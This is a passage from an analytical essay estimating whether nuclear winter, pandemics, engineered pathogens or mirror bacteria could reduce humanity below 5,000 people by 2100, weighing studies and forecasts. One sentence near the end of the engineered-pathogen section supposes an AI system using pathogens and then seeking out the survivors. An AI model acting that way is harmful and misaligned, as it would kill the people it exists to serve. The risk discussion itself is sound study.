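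Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports Xia's own caution that the study simplifies a complex food system. The results depend heavily on the assumption about trade. Stopping trade would leave about 5% of people without enough food even without a war. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none of it at home and ate all the grain they now feed to animals, the model shows enough for everyone in the 47 Tg case, where the table has 2.5 billion starving. Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled continued trade together with a rapid move to seaweed, greenhouses, relocated crops and factory-made protein. They found that these measures could prevent many, and potentially all, famine deaths after a severe nuclear winter. Governments seem very unlikely to cooperate this well just after a nuclear war, but the result suggests that mass starvation is not physically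 inevitable.

Other simplifications make the count of survivors too high. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. Another study found that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut production by up to 70%. If a 70% loss came entirely on top of the 150 Tg case, there would be enough food for about 410 million people instead of 1.4 billion. Nobody has tested crop models in a real field under such dim light. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity, are now growing plants in chambers to check the models. A 2026 study found that deeper frost would probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere, so some people with food might lack running water.

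The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that food, water, power and finance are so interdependent that even a "limited" exchange could start failures far from any explosion. These failures could easily kill more people than the table shows, but they would be worst for people who depend on distant suppliers. Hundreds of millions of small farmers depend on such suppliers much less than people in cities do.

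### Damage to the ozone layer

Soot would also destroy much of the ozone that protects the surface from ultraviolet light, because it would heat the stratosphere and speed up the reactions that break ozone down. Nitrogen oxides from the explosions and fires would add a little more damage. Charles Bardeen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a 150 Tg war would deplete the world's ozone for about 15 years, with a loss of 75% at the worst point. At first the soot would block the ultraviolet light. As the sky cleared, the ultraviolet index, on which weather services class 11 as extreme, would exceed 35 in the tropics for about four years and 45 in summer near the South Pole for about three.

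Stronger ultraviolet light would hurt the places that escape the worst of the cold, but it wouldn't kill most survivors. A pale-skinned farmer in New Zealand could burn within minutes, and unprotected people and animals would suffer eye damage. Clothing, hats and glasses block most of the ultraviolet, and people could work at dawn and dusk. Plants and plankton can't take shelter, but researchers have found that ultraviolet light adds much to crop losses only after the largest wars.

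### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that 150 Tg of soot in the stratosphere would be a disaster, but they disagree about whether a war would put that much there. The atomic bombings started a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. A firestorm is a single huge fire that draws in air from all sides and sends up a tall column of smoke.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, challenged Robock's figures in 2018. They studied the war between India and Pakistan that Robock had assumed would put 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. When they put 5 Tg there in their climate model, it produced similar cooling. But when they simulated the fires, they got about 3.7 Tg of soot, and almost all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain would soon remove it. With that soot, they found much less cooling and no nuclear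 winter.

Robock's group replied that the simulated fire burned in an area resembling an American suburb, which has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that the simulation stopped too early. Reisner's group ran it again with more fuel and still found little soot reaching the stratosphere. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the planet only when there was a lot of burnable material per square metre. Tarshish and Romps (2022) added that water vapour condensing in the smoke column releases heat, which helps push soot into the stratosphere, so fire models without moisture probably underestimate how high it rises.

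The dispute is unresolved. The Los Alamos group's data and code are hard to obtain, so outsiders can't easily repeat its work. Reisner's 2018 study also covered a war of 100 small weapons, so it provides little direct evidence about a war of 4,400 larger ones. The more alarming results come from a small number of researchers, and many later studies of crops, fish and ozone use the same few climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

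Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly supported nuclear winter, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike has shaped their work, since a country has less reason to attack if its own harvests would then fail. He also criticises them for not working with their civilian colleagues. His argument is a good reason for the laboratories to publish their code. But it isn't evidence about how much of Delhi or Chicago would burn, and researchers who favour disarmament also have motives that could shape their work.

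The US Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee did no new modelling, left out fallout as instructed, and mostly avoided saying which side was right. It described large gaps in knowledge of the fuel in modern cities, how fires spread through rubble, how high the smoke rises and how much of it rain removes. It called for several teams to run the same cases on different models, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming.

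The committee's scenarios are smaller than the usual worst case. Its largest war uses 2,000 warheads, about half the number now deployed, and the committee thinks countries are more likely to use around 50% of their arsenals than all of them. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 70 Tg instead of 150. The true amount could be higher if attackers hit the densest cities first, or lower if they mainly aimed at missile silos in open country. For present arsenals, 150 Tg seems near the top of the plausible range.

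The committee noted that once the smoke is thick enough, adding more may reduce sunlight by less and less, so doubling 150 Tg wouldn't double the damage. But it also noted that spreading snow and ice reflect sunlight and could keep the planet cold after the soot has gone. Most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, too early to show how long that cold might last.

No newer work has resolved the dispute. Speakers at a meeting described in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) repeated that large amounts of soot could cause Ice Age cold, and added that damage to fish stocks would limit how much fishing could make up for lost harvests. The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel to examine the effects of nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. Its report is expected in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

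If Reisner is right about larger wars too, most of humanity would still have harvests, while over a billion people might if Robock is right. The difference is several billion lives, but even the worse outcome would leave a population hundreds of thousands of times larger than the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 people.

### Islands that could feed themselves

In 2023, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for island countries that could keep a working society through a severe nuclear winter. They first selected islands that could still produce enough food, then compared them on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best. About 35 million people live in these five countries, so humanity would stay above 5,000 if more than one in 7,000 of them survived.

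Boyd and Wilson then examined New Zealand more closely and were less reassured. The country has food, but it depends on imports to grow, process and deliver it. It closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports its petrol and diesel. Tractors, milk tankers and fishing boats would stop when the diesel ran out unless the government rationed it or farmers made a substitute from crops such as rapeseed. Most of New Zealand's electricity comes from rivers, underground heat and wind, so the power might stay on for some time, but turbines and transformers need parts that the country can't make. So do water pumps, telephones and farm machinery. Most medicines are also imported. Boyd and Wilson thought that without preparation, failures in these systems could bring rapid social breakdown even while there was enough to eat.

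They were asking whether a modern society could last and help restart civilisation elsewhere, which is much harder than keeping a few thousand people alive. If New Zealand lost its fuel, power, hospitals and government, and 999 of every 1,000 people died, about 5,300 would remain. The survivors would have sheep, cattle, potatoes, seed, firewood, and fish and shellfish along the coast. Many would know how to farm, though fewer would know how to do it without machines.

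David Denkenberger, who studies ways of feeding people after such disasters, has objected that refugees could overwhelm New Zealand. Their arrival could cause terrible suffering and perhaps war. But the nearest large population is in Australia, over 1,500 kilometres away by sea, and anyone coming from Asia would need a ship with enough fuel and food to travel thousands of kilometres. Those who arrived would also count towards the number of survivors. Refugees could bring the population below 5,000 only if they and the New Zealanders destroyed nearly all the country's livestock, seed and fishing boats.

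### Does nuclear winter lead to extinction?

In *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Steven Starr of Physicians for Social Responsibility argues that nuclear war might cause human extinction. In his scenario, a war produces up to 180 Tg of soot. Temperatures in the main farming regions of North America and Eurasia fall below freezing every day for one to three years, and there is no growing season for perhaps a decade. Most people and large animals starve. Starr doubts that the few survivors could live in the radioactive and toxic aftermath, but he calls extinction "debatable" and considers the argument over it a distraction from the danger.

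Starr makes a good case that most people could die if the high estimates of soot are right, but he doesn't show how the rest would. The daily frosts he describes are in northern farming regions, and by his own figures the Southern Hemisphere would lose 35% of its sunlight, half the loss in the north. The poisoned environment would be worst in the countries under attack, and most of the survivors would be elsewhere. He compares the result to the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Toon draws the same comparison, but describes that event as physically similar and "more extreme".

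Others have spoken of extinction but explained less. Masao Tomonaga, a survivor of the Nagasaki bomb and a deputy chair of the UN panel, told reporters the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). He said this at the panel's first meeting, before it had produced any findings. A Lancet Commission considers extinction through nuclear famine possible but unlikely, according to *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100*, an account of its report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

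Ladish puts the chance that a full-scale war causes extinction below 1%, even if the major powers use their entire arsenals. He expects some farming to remain possible near the equator and thinks small groups would seize and guard enough food to give themselves time to adapt. He also finds Reisner's case against Robock more persuasive than the reply, and notes that military planners know about nuclear winter and could choose targets outside cities. This last reason is weak, because leaders who believed they were already losing everything might not care about the climate, and threatening cities is part of how deterrence works.

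Ladish's conclusion doesn't depend on that reason, or even on Reisner's work. Luke Oman, one of Robock's co-authors in 2007, accepted the 150 Tg simulation and still put the chance that it would cause extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Both men's estimates are personal judgements of the chance of literal extinction. Nobody has modelled in detail how human groups would adapt to such a winter, so Oman's range looks too precise, but "under 1%" seems right for current arsenals and, if anything, too high. A fall below 5,000 is more likely than extinction, but only slightly so in the first years, because almost any famine that left hundreds of people alive would leave many thousands.

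Ladish's estimate covers the weapons that existed when he made it, and future arsenals could change the result. The world economy is far larger than in the 1980s, so a determined arms race could produce more warheads than the 70,000 that existed then.

### From 83 million people to 5,000

A famine that killed 99% of humanity would leave 83 million people alive. It would be much worse than Xia's worst case, and still several times worse if missing supplies cut production in that case by a further 70%. To bring the population below 5,000, famine and its consequences would then have to kill all but one in every 16,600 of the survivors. Those survivors would include many of the people with the best land, the largest stores and the most useful skills.

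Several things would have to be true at once:

- **The soot would have to be near or above the highest estimates and stay up for years.** A winter like the one in the 47 Tg case wouldn't be nearly enough, since even without trade Xia's team found food for over four billion people.
- **Farming would have to fail almost everywhere.** That includes Australian wheat, potatoes and other hardy crops in New Zealand, and whatever still grows in the tropics. Five thousand people could live on the harvest from a few thousand hectares, even with poor yields.
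- **Other food would have to fail too.** In the 150 Tg case the growth of ocean plankton, on which fish ultimately depend, falls by 37%. That is a severe loss, but fishing communities with few people left to feed might still catch enough.
- **Nobody could keep a large enough store.** The world holds roughly nine months of food for everyone. Feeding 5,000 people for ten years would take about one part in 125,000 of it, or some 10,000 tonnes of wheat, and a single large grain ship carries several times that. People would have to eat, burn, spoil or fight over nearly every such store before a small group could secure one.
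- **The failures would have to happen everywhere within the same few years.** If one valley or coast recovered while others starved, its people could multiply again or supply seed to their neighbours.

These failures would be connected because they share a cause, the cold, but its severity would vary greatly from place to place. It would be deadliest in the middle of northern continents and mildest around southern oceans, where there are tens of millions of people, few targets and little fallout. If another cause of death also reached those people, such as an engineered disease released during the same war, they would lose much of that protection.

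## Pandemics: why infection leaves survivors, and what could change that

Distance would protect New Zealand from much of the harm of a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere, but a single traveller could bring an infection there. The survivors of a pandemic are the people who never catch the disease and those who recover from it. A disease could reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people only if these two groups together numbered fewer than that.

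### Escaping infection and recovering from it

The number of people who escape depends first on the disease's basic reproduction number (R0), the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The simplest model of an epidemic assumes that everyone on Earth mixes at random, so that a herder in Mongolia is as likely to infect someone in Lima as a neighbour. Let *z* be the share of people who have caught the disease by the end. Each of them has enough contact with others to infect R0 people, so the average person has R0 × *z* potentially infecting contacts over the whole epidemic. By chance some people have more than that and some have none. With random mixing, the share who have none is exp(−R0 × *z*), and these are the people who escape. So

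*z* = 1 − exp(−R0 × *z*).

Epidemiologists call this the final-size equation. With an R0 of 2, *z* is about 0.8. The epidemic dies out with about a fifth of humanity uninfected, because by then most of the people each case meets have already had the disease.

| R0 | Disease with roughly this R0 | Share who escape | People who escape, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Influenza in 1918 | 20% | 1.7 billion |
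| 3 | Covid-19, first strain | 6% | 490 million |
| 5 | Smallpox | 0.7% | 58 million |
| 10 | | 0.0045% | 380,000 |
| 12 | Measles, low estimate | 0.0006% | 51,000 |
| 14.3 | Measles, middle estimate | 0.00006% | 5,000 |
| 18 | Measles, high estimate | 0.0000015% | 130 |

In this model, fewer than 5,000 people escape infection only if R0 is above about 14. Measles may be that infectious, but hardly any other known disease is.

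The people who recover are a much bigger obstacle to extinction. If everyone caught a disease with an infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die) of 99.9%, about 8.3 million would recover. A higher R0 would not reduce that number, because it would only lead to infections among the few people who would otherwise have escaped. A disease with an R0 of 15 would miss about 2,500 people, so it would have to kill all but one in 3.3 million of those it infected to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

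No known disease that spreads easily between people kills nearly everyone it infects. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) points out that rabies and septicaemic plague kill nearly 100% of untreated patients. But those are case fatality rates, which count only people ill enough for someone to notice. Even rabies may have silent survivors. In 2012, Amy Gilbert and colleagues tested 63 people in two communities in the Peruvian Amazon, where vampire bats carry the virus. Seven had antibodies against it, and only one reported having had the vaccine. The other six may have fought off an infection or been exposed to too little of the virus to fall ill. Rabies also almost never passes from one person to another.

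### How real epidemics differ from the equation

The equation's least realistic assumption is that people mix at random, and dropping it usually raises the predicted number of survivors. In an epidemic with an R0 of 15, a person with the average number of contacts has about a one in 3.3 million chance of escaping infection, while someone with a tenth as many contacts has a 22% chance. If only one person in a thousand had so few contacts, 1.9 million of them would never catch the disease. This figure excludes people who are completely cut off, such as the roughly ten thousand uncontacted people in the Americas.

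People also change their behaviour once they see others dying. Thorstad (2023) cites an estimate in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that simple measures such as restrictions on movement cut the number of Covid-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Covid-19 killed around 1% or less of the people it infected. A disease that killed half of those it infected would frighten people far more, and many who could stay away from others would do so without a government order.

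A very deadly disease can also limit its own spread. Patients who die within days have less time to infect anyone, and patients too ill to get out of bed meet fewer people. Biologists therefore often expect a trade-off between how deadly a germ is and how well it spreads. The trade-off is weaker when people pass on the infection before they feel ill. People with untreated HIV, for example, can infect others for years before they develop AIDS, and nearly all of them eventually die of it.

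Infection leaves some survivors partly because people inherit different immune systems. About 1% of people with northern European ancestry carry two copies of a gene variant that makes them highly resistant to most strains of HIV. Nobody can predict how common resistance to a new disease would be. But if even one person in a million were resistant, 8,300 people would survive, though they would be so scattered that many might never meet.

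The equation can also overestimate the number of survivors, because it describes a single epidemic that burns out, whereas some diseases persist in animals and come back. Suppose a remote community has a 5% chance each year that the disease will arrive. It would have about a 2% chance of staying free of the disease from 2027 to the end of 2100. If the annual risk were 1%, that chance would be 48%. Isolation that works very well for a few months may therefore give little protection over a lifetime. People who recovered might be immune in later outbreaks, but their children would not be.

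The slow, HIV-like infection that Turchin and Green describe could also reach islanders and villagers who would have turned ships away if they had known about it. But it would still need contact to spread, and the most isolated groups have very little contact with outsiders.

The equation also assumes that contacts with the dead are lost, so people meet fewer others as the population shrinks. If the survivors instead crowded together and kept meeting as many living people as before, more of them would catch the disease. In the simplest model of this kind, a disease that killed everyone it infected would eventually infect everybody, even with an R0 of 2. Frightened people might well crowd into camps or around the last supplies of food, but they would have to keep doing so everywhere, even as those around them died, until only a few thousand people were left.

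### What epidemics have done to people

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a quarter and a half of the population in about five years, or more by some estimates. The death rate varied widely by region. In a 2022 study, Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to see where farmland had gone back to wild plants. They found sharp declines in Scandinavia, France and central Italy, but little sign of decline in much of central and eastern Europe. Plague then returned many times. Economic historians estimate that England had about 4.8 million people before the plague, 2.6 million after the first wave and 1.9 million a century later. This is the clearest historical case of repeated waves keeping a population down, and England's population was still hundreds of times larger than 5,000.

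The earlier plague of Justinian is harder to judge. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put its sixth-century death toll at 25 million, over 10% of the world's population at the time. If most of those deaths occurred within five years, the plague would count as a global catastrophe by the XPT's definition. Some historians doubt that the toll was anywhere near so high.

The worst losses followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas after 1492. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Alexander Koch and colleagues that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population, leaving about 6 million of some 60 million people by 1600. War, forced labour and hunger brought by the colonists also contributed. There were many epidemics, of smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases new to the people who caught them. Three epidemics that each kill 60% of those still alive leave 6.4% of the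 original population, even though none of the three is extraordinarily deadly.

Some peoples lost even more. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. These figures are uncertain because people who fled to neighbouring groups can be counted as dead. If the 98% figure is right, it is the closest historical example of what an extinction-level pandemic would have to do. A pandemic that killed 98% of people today would still leave 166 million. Reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people would take almost 21 halvings of the population, and a 98% loss amounts to between five and six.

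The 1918 influenza is the best test of isolation, because it spread almost everywhere within months. It killed 1% to 5% of the world's population. In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought it to Western Samoa, where the New Zealand administration had imposed no quarantine. About 8,500 people died there, or 22% of the population, most of them within two months. In American Samoa, less than 100 km away, nobody died of the disease. The governor, John Poyer, kept ships' passengers from landing, and Samoans patrolled the coast to turn back boats.

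Isolation did not help remote communities once the infection got in. In Brevig Mission, a village on the coast of Alaska, influenza killed 72 of about 80 adults in less than a week. Few people in such places had any immunity, and when everyone fell ill at once, nobody could fetch water or keep the fires going. A disease's death rate in cities with nurses may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the isolated groups that are supposed to outlast it. The two Samoas still show that a community of thousands can keep out a disease that reaches nearly everyone else if it acts in time, and that it needs little more than boats to do so.

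### What disease has done to other species

Disease sometimes wipes out a species. *Extinction of the human species* reports that disease contributed to 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. In most of those cases, other causes, such as hunting or habitat loss, also contributed.

The best case of disease wiping out a mammal species comes from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Black rats arrived by ship in 1899, and the island's native Maclear's rat disappeared within about five years. In 2008, Kelly Wyatt and colleagues examined museum specimens and found DNA from a parasite of black rats in some of the Maclear's rats caught after 1899, but in none caught earlier. Thorstad counts the loss of Maclear's rat as the only confirmed extinction of a mammal by disease. A second native species, the bulldog rat, died out at about the same time, but the evidence that disease was to blame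 is weaker.

The native rats were especially vulnerable to extinction. They all lived on one island of 135 square kilometres, so no distant population could escape infection. The black rats carried the parasite without dying out, so it persisted even as the native rats became rare. Humans, by contrast, live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and they can work out that strangers are making them ill.

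Amphibians have fared much worse. The chytrid fungus attacks the skin of frogs, toads and salamanders, and its spores can swim through water. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to the decline of 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct. Other researchers have questioned how many of those declines the evidence ties to the fungus, but nobody disputes that it has destroyed many populations. A frog can catch it from a pond without meeting another sick frog. Some species also carry it without much harm and pass it to species that die. This combination of infection from the environment and hosts that survive to spread it is the most worrying precedent for humans, because it removes most of the benefit of keeping away from other people.

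### The chance of a natural pandemic this bad

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. The fossil record shows that humans and similar species have lasted a long time, so he estimates that the natural risk of extinction has been under 1 in 2,000 per century. Modern travel and crowded cities may have raised the risk from disease, while medicine and public health have lowered it. Ord thinks the overall change is unlikely to be large enough to make extinction probable, so he expects most of the remaining risk to come from a permanent collapse of civilisation.

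Thorstad objects that this does not support a figure as high as 1 in 10,000, because probabilities can be far smaller than that and no one would expect 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 to include an existential catastrophe. A reader replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 natural pandemics of all kinds, some of them much deadlier than Covid-19. The reader is right, but supporting the figure would still require showing how often a natural disease both kills over 90% of the people it infects and spreads around the world, and there is no recorded example. *Extinction of the human species* goes further and says its author knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

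A natural disease that left only a few thousand people alive would have to be nearly as infectious and deadly as one that killed everyone, so using the tournament's threshold instead of literal extinction makes little difference here.

### Engineered pathogens

Evolution doesn't favor combining extreme infectiousness with an extreme death rate, but a person might want to. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that no existing disease has all the worst features, but that each occurs in some disease, and that advances in biotechnology might allow someone to combine them. As examples of wide reach, they cite chickenpox and a common herpes virus, which can infect over 95% of a population. But a disease that missed 5% of humanity would still leave 415 million people uninfected, far more than 5,000.

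Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk in three ways and warn that all three are rough guesses. The first is an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. The second starts from a government-commissioned assessment of accidents in research on dangerous pathogens. They scale its estimate up to the whole world and add deliberate misuse, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in existential catastrophe.

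The third uses the record of past terrorism and war. The number of deaths per event roughly follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event less likely by the same factor, about three for biological and chemical terrorism. If this pattern holds for the largest attacks, each attack has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of killing more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a disaster eventually leads to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000.

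| Method | Chance of extinction or existential catastrophe over a century |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants (to 2100) | 1 in 50 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law for terrorism | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law for war | about 1 in 20,000 |

The survey's figure is by far the highest and the only one given without any reasoning. The other estimates depend on the chance that a terrible pandemic goes on to kill everyone, which nobody has measured. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". Their 10% in the power-law estimates looks far too high for a fall below 5,000, because five billion deaths today would leave 3.3 billion people alive, 660,000 times the threshold. Those estimates also extend a straight line through attacks that mostly killed a handful of people, which doesn't account for isolated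 villages or people who recover.

They reply that the estimates may equally be too low, because all of them rest on the past, when few people had the skills to do serious harm with biology, and that could change. They add that uncertainty about a very small probability is itself a reason for concern, since there are more ways for the true figure to be higher than lower. This is a reasonable argument for spending money on prevention, which is what they were advocating, but it doesn't help determine whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

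Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30 over the next century, more than 200 times the power-law result for terrorism. The two figures measure different outcomes, because Ord's includes the permanent collapse of civilisation. Ord supports the estimate with several observations. Biotechnology is improving quickly and becoming cheaper. Dangerous pathogens have escaped from even the most secure laboratories. The Soviet Union once employed 9,000 scientists to turn diseases into weapons, and states might one day want a deterrent that threatens everyone. As more people gain access to a technique, the chance grows that one of them wants to cause a global disaster.

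Thorstad accepts most of these facts but denies that they justify an estimate of 1 in 30. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories, but the government-commissioned assessment of such research considered at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. The Soviet programme was huge, but an expert Thorstad quotes concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. States that want a deterrent already have nuclear weapons, which, unlike pathogens, they can aim. Some people might want to kill everyone, but that doesn't show that they will be able to.

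The sources disagree about the standard example of people with that wish. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, after failing to make a weapon from anthrax. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say it sought biological weapons to cause extinction, and Ord says much the same. Thorstad says this is false. *Extinction of the human species* describes a plan to kill everyone except the cult's own several thousand members. If that is right, the cult was not aiming at literal extinction, but it may have intended to leave a number of survivors close to the tournament's threshold.

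Thorstad's claim that experts are deeply sceptical is less convincing. Thorstad quotes researchers who call it a myth that terrorists could use new techniques to make radically new pathogens. But the biorisk experts in the XPT gave a median probability of 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens, compared with the superforecasters' 0.01%, so at least some specialists are not so sceptical. What amateurs can do now is also weak evidence of what they could do in 2085.

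This debate is also hard to judge from outside because many people who worry about these risks withhold details on purpose, for the same reason that the XPT's organisers kept pathogens out of the main tournament. Thorstad complains that it has been hard to get them to say exactly what the threat is. Withholding the details is sensible, but it prevents anyone else from checking whether they would justify the number. Thorstad has shown that Ord's published argument doesn't support 1 in 30, but that doesn't mean the risk is negligible.

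The arithmetic is a separate reason to think a fall below 5,000 is much less likely than a pandemic that ends civilisation. An engineered disease might kill most of the people it infects and spread before anyone notices. It would still have to reach nearly every island, desert camp and forest village, and then kill all but a few thousand of the people it reached, despite their inherited differences and any quarantine or treatment. An attacker can't test in advance whether a disease would do that to eight billion people. According to *Extinction of the human species*, extinction is most plausible if one or more pathogens acted together with other causes. An example would be an AI system that could use pathogens and then look for the people they had missed.

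### Mirror bacteria

Almost everything so far assumes that the disease spreads from person to person, or from animals that people meet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of mirror bacteria, which might not need to spread in either way. Many of the molecules of life can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms, with "right-handed" DNA and "left-handed" building blocks for proteins. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from present life, but *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) concluded that scientists might be able to create one in a decade or more and should not do so.

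Their concern begins with the immune system, which recognises germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Much of it would fail to detect a mirror bacterium or break it down. Ordinary bacteria constantly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the body clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead keep growing until they killed their host, even without the special features that make other germs dangerous. The same could be true in animals and plants. Outside the body, viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could therefore build up in soil and water and expose people repeatedly. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of these researchers were sceptical at first,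 and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

This changes both parts of the population calculation. The final-size equation no longer applies, because people could catch the infection from soil or dust without meeting anyone. A village that turned away every stranger would be safe only until birds, ocean currents or wind brought the bacteria. People who recovered might not be immune afterwards. The loss of crops and livestock would also threaten people who never became infected. In 2017 Snyder-Beattie described the risk of extinction from biological weapons as possibly extremely low. *The Four Pillars* (ASB, 2025), which the same researcher wrote under initials, calls biological risks more severe than is widely appreciated and suggests that a mirror bacterium might spread worldwide within several months.

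Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain more fully what might hold the bacteria back. Cooper signed the 2024 warning and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, so both are on the worried side. Most sugars and other foods in nature have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it would probably grow more slowly than its rivals. But some nutrients have no handedness, and they are common enough in soil, fresh water and living bodies that Cooper and Sweere expect it to survive on them. Heat, cold and drying would kill it about as easily as they kill other bacteria. Many introductions to new places would fail, but any population that took hold would be almost impossible to remove, so the risk would grow with every new introduction.

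They also list parts of the immune system that might still work, including defences that don't depend on the shape of a molecule and immune cells that can swallow particles they don't recognise. To guess how bad an infection could be, Cooper and Sweere look at children born with either of two rare genetic disorders that each disable a large part of the immune system. At least 40% of these children die despite intensive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably get past more defences than either disorder removes, and most patients would not get intensive treatment. But the comparison is only an analogy, because these children are exposed to every ordinary germ at once, and a 40% death rate would not come close to causing extinction unless people kept getting infected.

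Repeated exposure could kill people who would survive a single pandemic. Suppose mirror bacteria began to spread at the end of 2040. To fall from 8.3 billion to below 5,000 by the end of 2100, the population would have to shrink by a little over 21% a year, after counting births. A single pandemic would need a much higher death rate, but this decline would have to continue for 60 years, and the people still alive after the first ten or twenty would tend to be those with the strongest resistance, the cleanest surroundings or the best supply of medicine.

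Other biologists agree that nobody should create the bacteria but are less sure that people would be helpless. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that a few ordinary bacteria have outer coats made from mirror-image building blocks, and that people can make antibodies against them. A vaccine based on one such coat has produced antibodies in the laboratory. Imperiale and Casadevall would not want to rely on antibodies alone, because the body probably couldn't mount the stronger response that depends on cutting up a germ's proteins. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist undetected, which would mean the living world can cope with them, but they acknowledge that there is no evidence of this.

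Some of the disagreement is about which organism people have in mind. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* points out that the warning concerns bacteria that feed on organic matter. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, because a virus needs its host's cellular machinery, which would have the wrong handedness. The Connected Ideas Project, a more general critic, sees the warning as the latest in a line of alarms about new biology. That is a reason to ask for good evidence, but we can't learn from earlier false alarms how a mirror bacterium would grow in soil. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that participants at two symposia in Japan wanted an evidence-based framework for weighing risks against benefits. Direct evidence would require making a mirror bacterium, which most of the field wants nobody to do, so researchers have to rely on mirror molecules and on how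 ordinary bacteria behave in mirror nutrients.

Policy researchers have mostly taken the danger as given. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, put prevention first and treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. Adamala and colleagues agree, because no drug or crop could protect whole ecosystems. This seems right as a judgement about preventing a disaster, but keeping the population above 5,000 may not require protecting whole ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues allow that countermeasures might give limited or local protection, and Cooper and Sweere expect some existing antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, although patients whose immune systems gave little help might still die. Supplying a few thousand people with filtered air, clean water, medicine and food from sealed greenhouses for decades would be extremely hard, but it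 is a far smaller task than saving the world's forests and farms.

Purpose-built refuges would also add most in this case. Beckstead doubted their value largely because so many remote people would survive an ordinary pandemic without them. If the infection were in the soil, remote people would be exposed too, but a refuge that stayed sealed and made its own food might still protect its occupants. No such refuge exists today. Nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would spread as widely or kill as reliably as the 2024 warning suggests they could, but of the biological dangers under discussion, they have the clearest means of reaching people whom distance would otherwise protect, as it did in American Samoa.

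## Whether the survivors could dwindle below 5,000 in later decades

A nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave far more than 5,000 people alive after the first few years, but the survivors could still dwindle below that number by the end of 2100, the end of the period covered by the XPT's extinction questions. If a disaster left 83 million people alive at the end of 2030, the population would have to shrink by 13% a year for 70 years to reach 5,000. The rate would be 7% a year for 800,000 survivors, about 4% for 80,000 and 0.7% for 8,300.

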